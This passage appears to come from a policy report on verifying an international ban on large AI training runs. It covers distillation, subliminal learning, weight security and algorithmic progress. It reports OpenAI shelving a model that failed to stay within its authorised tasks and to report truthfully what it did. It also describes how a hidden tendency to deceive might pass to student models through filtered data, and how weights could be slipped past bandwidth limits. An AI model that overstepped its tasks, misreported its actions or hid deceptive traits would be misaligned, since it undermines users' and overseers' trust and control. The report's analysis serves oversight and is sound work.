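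The accusers have an interest in the matter, since they sell the models in question and Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China. Tian Feng is a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at SenseTime, one of the seven laboratories Anthropic named. He told the state newspaper Global Times that distillation was a common way to compress models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also quotes him calling the accusations a tactic to "kick away the ladder".

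Some of the evidence does not depend on the companies. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. The documents do not show who ran the fraudulent accounts, but they are strong evidence that distillation is widespread. Reuters also reported, in an article published by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

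A developer that had trained a forbidden model would not need fraudulent accounts, because it would own the teacher model. Matching the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, at 5,000 tokens each, would require 755 billion tokens. The 100,000 chips in the worked case could in theory generate 20 million tokens per second and finish in under eleven hours. At a tenth of that speed, they would take between four and five days.

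Training a student with 100 billion weights on all of this text would use about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the original run. A treaty that limits only the size of training runs might well allow it, especially if the student started from an existing lawful model. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count the teacher's computation towards the student's total, or forbid training on a prohibited model's outputs. Inspectors would then have to work out where a student's training data came from.

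The student would be weaker than its teacher, but it might still be dangerous. Anthropic claims its safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. It also reports that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the general reasoning ability the student picks up. It gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

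### Traits passed through generated data

Inspectors who read a model's training data might still not recognise what the model had learned from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, and it developed the teacher's preference for owls. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning.

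Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their explanation is that the teacher's preference corresponds to a small shift in its weights, and that a student starting from the same weights tends to shift in the same direction when trained to imitate the teacher on any material. In two open models, Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal had almost the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers to the teacher's internal activity, and that training installed a similar set in the student. When they removed that set from the teacher before the teacher wrote the number lists, students acquired almost none of the preference.

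Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disappeared when all the student's weights were trained instead of a LoRA correction. The effect also depended on context. One student answered "wolf" 50 per cent of the time with the background instructions used in training, but 13 per cent without them, close to the 9 per cent for an untrained model.

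Feng, Springer and colleagues confirmed part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model instructed to love cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3 per cent of the time after training that adjusted all their weights, and 87 per cent of the time after training with the smallest possible LoRA correction. But training all the weights could also transfer the preference, given far more data, so it is too strong to call the effect an artefact of LoRA.

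Different models can also pass on preferences this way, though much less strongly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small open models. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19 per cent did so, by a median of 0.8 points.

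The effect therefore matters most for a violator's own later models, especially any that share a base with the forbidden one. If the forbidden model had a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive its users, models trained on its outputs might inherit the fault even if the violator filtered out visible signs of it. But these experiments mainly concern simple preferences, and do not show that a student model can learn to write software or design a weapon from lists of numbers. Those abilities are more likely to pass through ordinary distillation, where the training data shows how to do the work.

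### A cancelled release: GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also keep a model they decide not to release. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI cancelled only the release and reportedly kept the base model for further training, though some journalists described the decision as a cancellation, including Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

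OpenAI broke no ban by training or keeping the model, and its decision makes commercial sense. The faults OpenAI described were in the model's behaviour, which further training might correct, and discarding the base model would have wasted an expensive run.

If a treaty body responded to a prohibited run by forbidding the developer to release the model, the public could not use it, but the developer could still run it internally, distil it or train a successor from it. To end those uses, the developer would have to delete every copy, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that it had.

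### Chips and secured sites

Running the weights at scale takes a great deal of equipment, even though copying them takes little. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of fast memory, the model in the worked case barely fits on ten, so 16 is a reasonable minimum. The table shows the most text that different numbers of chips could produce if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, though real output would be lower.

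| Chips | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,200 | 280 million |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 17 billion |
| 100,000 | 20 million | 1.7 trillion |

Someone with a stolen copy of the model and 16 chips would need about 2,500 years to produce the 250 trillion tokens that the original data centre could produce in 145 days. Chips therefore limit the use of a model somewhat as fissile material limits the use of a warhead design. But chips, unlike fissile material, are ordinary commercial goods, and many data centres have far more than 16.

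In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could track AI chips because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secured data centre and closely monitoring what the model does there. They acknowledge that most of their proposals need years of research first, and that governments can monitor a model's use only if they know about every running copy.

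They also propose limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that the group can still serve text but cannot join a large training run. A similar limit on a whole data centre would slow the theft of weights. A 10-megabit-per-second link can carry about 300,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, but would need more than 18 days to carry 2 terabytes of weights. A thief could cut this to under five days by compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality. The limit would also not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

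Whether these measures would be enough depends on the kind of harm. A criminal trying to defraud millions of people, or a government trying to automate its weapons research, needs many chips, which monitors could notice. Someone who wants one good answer about how to make a pathogen needs only a few. Monitoring chips does little to stop that person, so the weights must stay secure.

The weights from a prohibited run could quite possibly stay with the developer that trained them. A developer that has broken a ban to get ahead has little reason to share its model, and keeping the model private also protects it from distillation by outsiders. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models, although Chinese laboratories have tried to distil its public ones. Tighter defences can help protect public models too. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic estimated its new safeguards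 had cut the data harvested from it by 90 to 99 per cent, though the distillers reportedly turned to OpenAI instead.

The risk of losing a copy depends heavily on how many sites hold the weights. Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of losing a copy in any year, independently of the others. Over ten years, one site has about an 82 per cent chance of never losing a copy, but the chance that none of five sites loses one is only about 36 per cent. A single loss may be enough for the weights to spread, because whoever gets the copy can make more.

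### How quickly the model ages

A leak does less damage if the model is already out of date. In open competition, a model can become outdated within months. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was allegedly distilling an older one, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, evidently because it thought the new model's outputs were a better use of its accounts. If a government kept a forbidden model secure for a year or two, lawful developers might have built better ones by then.

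But this argument assumes that lawful developers keep improving their models, and a ban would slow them down. If the violator's model is ahead by L and lawful models improve by g each year, the lead lasts L/g years. A lead that would last one year in open competition would last four if the ban cut the rate of improvement to a quarter of what it was.

The weights must also stay secure for longer. With five sites and the same 2 per cent risk at each, the chance of a leak before others catch up rises from about 10 per cent to about 33 per cent. Progress might not stop altogether under a ban, because better methods could still improve models below the limit.

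A model's age also matters more for some harms than for others. An old model may be of little use for hacking once defenders have better tools and have fixed the flaws it can find. But its instructions for making a pathogen would remain just as useful unless someone had developed a vaccine or restricted the ingredients. Governments could keep working on these defences while a ban held back new models. If the ban stopped all other progress in AI, though, the violator would have the world's most capable model for as long as everyone else complied.

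## The methods learned during a prohibited training run

Even if inspectors erased every copy of the weights, the developer's staff would still know how they trained the model. They could train a similar one at lower cost, or teach other developers their methods.

### What the staff know

The developer knows the recipe that worked, which includes the model's design, the mixture of training data and settings such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Most of the recipe exists as code and settings files, because the computers needed them to carry out the run. These files are small. The 10-megabit-per-second link that would take weeks to transfer the weights could transfer a megabyte of settings in under a second.

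At four bytes per token, 83 trillion tokens of training data take up about 330 terabytes, some 166 times as much space as the weights. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data probably accounts for much of the recent improvement in training. If inspectors found and deleted the data, the developer could lose months of work selecting and generating text, though it might still have the programs that produced the data.

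The developer also knows which ideas failed. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), experiments now cost more than the final training run. Suppose the developer in the worked case used 1.5 times as much computation on experiments as on the run. The whole project then took 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but repeating the run with the known recipe would take only 5 × 10²⁶, or 60 per cent less. Experiment logs record much of this knowledge, but perhaps not why the staff gave up on an idea. *Hivemind* (2026), which concerns workplaces in general, lists awareness of past failures among the things employees never write down.

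Developers also learn how results change with scale. They train models of several sizes and fit a curve, called a scaling law, that predicts how a model's error falls as computation grows. The curve takes only a few numbers to write down, and a very large run shows whether it still holds at that size.

The skill of keeping a large run going is harder to record. If each chip fails once in five years on average, 100,000 chips will suffer about 55 failures a day, or nearly 8,000 during the 145-day run. Engineers can write programs to detect and replace faulty chips, but they also have to judge whether a sudden rise in the model's error comes from a bad chip, bad data or a bad setting, and whether to go back to an earlier saved version. A team with 100 chips would see a failure only once every 18 days, so it would get little practice.

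### Whether this knowledge requires a large run

A prohibited run adds little to a developer's knowledge if the developer could have learned the same things from small, lawful experiments. Inventing a method often takes very little computation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 methods used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that supports limits on AI development. He estimated the computation used to develop each method from the paper that introduced it.

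About half the methods would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or with eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2017, less than a ten-millionth of the computation used by the run in the worked case.

These figures understate the whole effort, because Barnett could not count unpublished failures and left out later tests at larger scale. He also found that the computation used to develop new methods was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median method among those that need substantial computation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

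Finding out how much an invention helps can take far more computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much extra computation it then needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

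Gundlach and colleagues then compared the two designs over a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to the scale of 2023 and estimated that the move to early Transformers had cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more data contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of an estimated 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012.

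The estimate depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, by about five orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI. The largest LSTM tested had about 20 million weights. Still, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from separate experiments. Methods that worked without much computation gave gains of up to 3.5 times, while the most valuable methods depended on scale.

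This fits Barnett's results. Researchers invented the Transformer using little compute, but nobody could measure its full advantage until someone trained large models with it. A prohibited run might likewise show that an idea lawful developers had already published, and perhaps dismissed, works much better at a scale they are not allowed to try.

Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the procedures for adjusting a model's weights during training. The best alternatives to the standard one saved only about a tenth of the computation for models with 1.2 billion weights, less than they saved for smaller models. Many earlier claims of larger savings came from comparisons with a badly tuned standard method. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found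 that the best choice changed with the size of the model and the amount of data in each step.

But some gains do last at larger scale. In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a newer optimiser kept an advantage of 20 to 30 per cent at 1.2 billion weights, and the advantage grew with longer training. It also beat the standard method in a single comparison at 8 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer that has completed a very large run knows which of its own ideas worked at small scale but failed at large scale.

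Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small experiments. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. They could see no pattern when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they could predict the larger models' error accurately. They concluded that others had missed the pattern because small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so a developer could do this work under almost any limit.

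They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate, and their largest model had less than 1/3,000 as many weights as the one in the worked case. As a simplified example, suppose the part of a model's error that more training can remove is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the computation used in training. Gundlach and colleagues measured a at about 0.09. If a developer believes that a is 0.10, it will underestimate this part of the error by a factor of s^0.01 for a run s times larger than those it has already carried out.

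If the legal limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer has trained up to it, the prohibited run is five times larger than the developer's largest earlier run, and the prediction is off by less than 2 per cent. If the largest earlier run used 5 × 10²² FLOP, the prohibited run is 10,000 times larger and the prediction is off by about 10 per cent. A developer that has worked close to the limit therefore learns little about the curve from a run somewhat above it. But the curve predicts average error rather than particular abilities, so the run would still show the developer what a model of that size can do. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably with scale.

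### How quickly the same result becomes cheaper

A developer that repeats the run later can also use better methods discovered elsewhere. Researchers measure this progress by what factor the computation needed for a given ability falls each year, and their estimates differ widely.

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. Using 231 language models, they found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a factor of three each year. Their data ended in 2023, and they considered only pretraining, the main phase of training, and not the later work that makes a model useful.

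Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training computation F according to

C = k ln F + b

where b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, since models in the same family share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But k came from only 12 models and varied between families, so their estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times a year.

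In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher examines how quickly developers can reach an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. For each of several levels of ability, he measured how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to train a model to that level fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using his own weights for each level was nearly 60-fold. His overall judgement was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better although its training took about a tenth of the computation.

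A critic who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the method was unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× per year. Newer developers may also have trained their models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often use more computation when answering, which the estimates leave out. The critic still agreed that 3× per year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

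At the low end, Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress is about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Ho guesses about tenfold in his Epoch AI essay, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three separate sources arrived at about three- or fourfold a year. But one of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

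The table applies the main estimates to the worked case. It shows what a developer would need two years later to match the result of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, using the same chips and again training for 145 days.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2,800 |
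| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 390 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.4 × 10²³ | 28 |

The original run needed 100,000 chips. Monitors could probably find a data centre with 11,000 chips, but 28 would fit in a small room. Governments cannot tell from present evidence which situation they would face.

### What this does to a fixed limit

Suppose the treaty permanently fixes its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could lawfully match the prohibited model after about 18 months if training efficiency tripled each year, 11 months if it rose sixfold, or seven months if it rose 16-fold. Developers that used the whole allowance could later surpass that model. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a lawful run of 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve as much as 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have at the start, which is about seven times the computation of the prohibited run.

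The treaty body could lower the limit each year to keep the permitted level of ability constant. If it divided the limit by three each year, the limit would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years, and 82 of the chips in the worked case could do that much computation in 145 days. If it divided the limit by six each year, the limit would be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an amount three chips could do in the same time. Inspectors can count the chips in large data centres, but they could not search every building that might hold three.

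These rates may be too high for a world with a ban, because they reflect the work of a whole field in which developers were free to train ever larger models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a limit on computation could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, because the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale. They also show that part of the measured progress may come from growth in computation alone. As developers train larger versions of one current design, it seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The apparent improvement over the LSTM, and other progress of this kind, would stop if training runs stopped growing.

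Barnett expects caps on computation to do less, since researchers could have invented many past methods under tight caps. But he counted inventions without measuring their value, so the few that his caps would have prevented might have mattered most. He suggests combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions on research.

The MIRI figures might be especially high for lawful developers under a ban, because catching up often involves distilling a stronger model. If everyone complied, lawful developers would have no model above the limit to learn from. The violator could learn from its own, at least until inspectors deleted it.

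None of these estimates measures how much a single prohibited run adds to progress. If the run's lessons leaked and doubled every developer's efficiency once, the limit would erode about eight months sooner if efficiency was already tripling each year, or less than five months sooner if it was growing sixfold. A leak would do less damage when methods were already improving quickly, because other developers would soon have made the same gain.

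### Whether the methods spread

Many training methods have spread through publication. Barnett could compile his list only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their training in detail. Of the 17 methods he identified in DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside the company. He thinks developers tend to cite their own work, so the share they take from others may be larger.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for evidence of the same spread in the performance of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used statistics to separate the effects of more computation, improvements common to all developers, and the lasting advantages of particular companies. The common improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. Improvements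 shared this widely can hardly have depended on secrets known to only one developer.

But they also found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. This could be because the best methods stay inside a few organisations, but it could also come from better data or stronger teacher models, which an outsider could copy without acquiring anyone's skill. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for computation, developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company that knows which of its own runs went well may therefore gain a good deal by repeating the recipe.

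At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, so secret methods mattered less than access to chips. A ban could change that by capping computation. Developers could then compete only through better methods, and what the violator learned would become more valuable to everyone working just below the limit.

Tacit skill could slow the spread of these methods because experts have limited time to pass it on, a bottleneck that *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes. *Hivemind* adds that employees often fail to share what they know even with colleagues, because they are busy or do not know who needs it. Both describe work in general. There is much less evidence about tacit skill in AI laboratories than MacKenzie and Spinardi gathered by interviewing weapons designers.

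AI skills may also spread more easily than weapons skills, because a weapons designer under a test ban cannot practise on real explosions, while an AI researcher can train hundreds of small models in a month and learn from each one. The main exception is the skill of running 100,000 chips together, which nobody can practise on a small system. Companies that trained very large models before the ban would already have staff who know how to do this, and some of these skills are also useful for serving a lawful model to millions of users. A violator without that experience would gain the most from the run, and another newcomer would find its engineers harder to replace than any other part of the project.

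A violator would probably publish nothing about the run, since a paper would be evidence of the breach. Its recipe could then stay secret for some time, especially if few people had seen all of it. It is harder to prevent engineers from changing employers, and those who leave take their judgement with them and may remember much of the recipe. If a government closed the developer as punishment, its engineers would need new jobs, most likely at other AI developers.

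## Showing others that it can be done

Developers who never hire one of those engineers still learn that a result is possible when they hear that a prohibited run achieved it. This knowledge is called demonstrated feasibility. A headline such as "Banned model broke into well-defended networks without human help" can convey it without revealing any of the weights or the recipe.

A rival needs a copy of the weights to use the model, and documents or experienced people to repeat the run cheaply. But developers who have neither the weights nor the methods can still learn from news reports that the run worked. A government can delete files and forbid engineers to talk, but it cannot make rivals forget that result. Punishing the developer may even convince rivals who had doubted the reports.

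Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives terms for these differences. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, and so are model weights. An idea hazard can do harm without such detail. Bostrom's examples include the "mere demonstration" that something like a nuclear bomb is possible, which makes it more likely that someone else will manage to copy it. He also describes an attention hazard, where pointing to an especially powerful idea that is already public increases the risk, because it shortens the search for someone who wants to do harm and has many possible methods to consider.

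Suppose a developer knows of five possible ways to reach some ability. Each would take a year to try, and only one works. Trying them in random order would take three years on average. If the developer learns which route worked for a rival, it needs one year. If it learns only that the rival succeeded, the search still takes three years on average, but the developer is less likely to give up after two failures.

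### Whether the atomic bomb had a secret

After 1945 some scientists argued that the United States had given away the bomb's main secret at Hiroshima by showing that it worked. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

Much of the public believed in a different kind of secret, a formula that a spy could carry abroad on a few sheets of paper. James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, rejected this in briefings that the National Security Archive (2025) has published in heavily censored form. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on.

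Frank's objection applies even more strongly to a headline than to a blueprint. Even with the spy Klaus Fuchs's description, the Soviet Union took four years to copy a bomb it knew would work. If Wiener meant the work involved, "halfway" seems too high. He was more plausibly right about the decision to start. Stalin had run a small bomb project since 1943, and he gave it top priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

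### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore set out to learn whether a country without access to secret research could design a bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one using only published sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The managers cut the team off from the rest of the laboratory's weapons work. The team could communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed whether an idea was right.

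The experiment was supposed to last a year but took about three. It ended in 1967 with a design for a fission weapon, which nobody built. Dobson recalled that Frank told the team the weapon would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

Wartime Los Alamos had more people, some of the world's best physicists and a stronger motive. The team listed its own advantages as "knowing that a bomb could be built" and having two decades of published research on relevant subjects. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage helped, because Livermore would have needed to compare the team with another that had the same library but didn't know whether a bomb was possible, and it couldn't have found such a team by 1964.

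Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of new American PhDs. The team also wrote that it could see no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing. Physicists already knew that hydrogen bombs worked, because several countries had exploded them, but that knowledge and a good library were not enough to design this harder weapon.

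Livermore classified almost everything about the experiment except that the team had succeeded and had used only open sources. The laboratory presumably released those two facts because few governments in the late 1960s still doubted that a newcomer could design a fission bomb.

### The fallout from the first hydrogen bomb

The United States exploded its first full hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon based on the same principle on 22 November 1955. Fuchs had left Los Alamos long before its scientists found that principle. In a secret history written in 1952, Hans Bethe argued that anyone who followed the designs Fuchs knew about would have failed, because American calculations had since shown that those designs were wrong on every important point.

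Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, proposed that the Americans themselves had given away the principle through the fallout from their Mike test. From the proportions of isotopes in the fallout, a skilled chemist could have worked out that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression, which was the central idea. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have drawn this conclusion and would have needed about three years to turn the idea into a bomb. They also found that the Americans had given British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that the British had learned the principle from it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, had wanted to postpone Mike partly because he thought the test would help the Soviet programme.

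Other veterans disagreed. According to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe at Los Alamos in 1947, doubted that Soviet scientists could have deduced Mike's construction from its debris. Edward Teller, who helped invent the American design, was among those who thought the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov could have invented it unaided.

The Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009) describes a Harvard seminar where historians returned to the question. David Holloway, who wrote a history of Stalin's bomb programme, rejected the theory about Mike's debris and found independent invention persuasive. Mark Kramer thought Soviet scientists might have combined their own work with an analysis of fallout from a later American test, Castle Bravo in 1954. Sakharov had told a colleague that he was not sure where the idea came from but thought it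 was independent.

The British example and the later work of Bethe's own panel on Soviet debris both show that scientists could learn the principle from fallout. But Holloway's rejection of the claim that the Soviet Union did so in 1952 is a good reason to doubt it.

The Soviet Union could have benefited from Mike even without collecting data from its fallout. At the same seminar, the physicist Richard Wilson suggested that knowing the other side had the answer might have been stimulus enough, and Holloway agreed. The largest Soviet explosion before 1955 released about 400 kilotons, while Mike released more than 10 megatons. Soviet physicists could infer from Mike's size alone that a much better design existed. Nobody has shown how many months this saved them.

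### How publicity spread GPT-3

The best study of demonstrated feasibility in AI is *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022). It investigated how other developers came to have models similar to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, over the next two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and published a paper about it, but did not release the weights. The study is now mostly of historical interest, since far more capable models have long been free to download.

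Rethink Priorities' summary, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, names getting access to computing power as the main obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3, followed by a shortage of skilled engineers. It ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped developers up, ahead of donated computing and free software for large training runs.

DeepMind and Google had plenty of chips and engineers. Cottier concluded that they had mainly lacked the knowledge that such models were very useful and that making them larger brought predictable gains. Most developers could do little with that knowledge, because they could not afford the chips. Showing that something can be done therefore most helps a rival that already has everything else it needs.

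How much a demonstration adds also depends on how surprising it is. Cottier combined three estimates of when experts would otherwise have expected a model of GPT-3's size:

| Basis of the estimate | Delay after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | 2 months | 50% |
| An informal remark by one researcher | 12 months | 20% |

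The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17. The three estimates differ so much that the average depends heavily on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement.

His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of the speedup came from inside knowledge, from the paper or from the excitement that followed. Managers may not fund an idea their scientists already believe in until someone else has made it work. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had already begun building larger models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

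Excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply only after people began posting examples on Twitter of what it could do. The GPT-3 paper had already reported that the model worked, so this looks more like Bostrom's attention hazard than new proof of feasibility. Methods also spread. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier found that researchers at leading companies still had strong incentives to publish details of how they trained their models.

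### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent "reasoning model", on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek previewed its own 69 days later, on 20 November. It released the full version, R1, with its weights on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says the rush to follow o1 may have been a "four minute mile" effect, in which one success persuades rivals to put more effort into the same goal. Several developers built reasoning models within months, some with much less computation than o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

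The o1 announcement showed that reasoning models were possible and gave other developers a strong hint about where to spend money. OpenAI reported that the model's results improved with more training by trial and error and with more time to think about each question. But OpenAI published little about its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made the model harder to distil.

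Parallel work probably explains much of DeepSeek's speed. Seven months before o1, it had published the trial-and-error training procedure it later used for R1. It could hardly have invented, tested and scaled up a new method in 69 days, especially as Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a training run. Distillation may have helped, but Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that developers usually also need to do their own large-scale trial-and-error training to achieve broad reasoning ability.

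The announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more of its chips into a project already under way, but no published record shows what it would have done otherwise. Epoch AI has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly everything it needed. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the gap between its results and DeepSeek's may have been longer than the gap between their announcements.

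The quality of a copy matters, as well as when it appears. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas this year's best open models can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its revenue.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a cleaner example because outsiders could not copy its outputs or read the full details of its design. Within seven months, an academic team built a program that came fairly close to matching it, scoring 80.3 per cent on one measure of accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90.2. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked and knew the broad outline of its design, but DeepMind published the details only on the day the team published its own program. Even in this case, nobody can tell how much the outline helped the team and how much it helped to know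 that the design worked.

### The four-month lag of open models

The developer of an open-weight model lets others download its weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on its index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

Other measurements of the gap between open and closed models vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found an open Chinese model that matched the index score of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.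 By then, however, the best closed model scored 60 on that index, while the open one scored 51.

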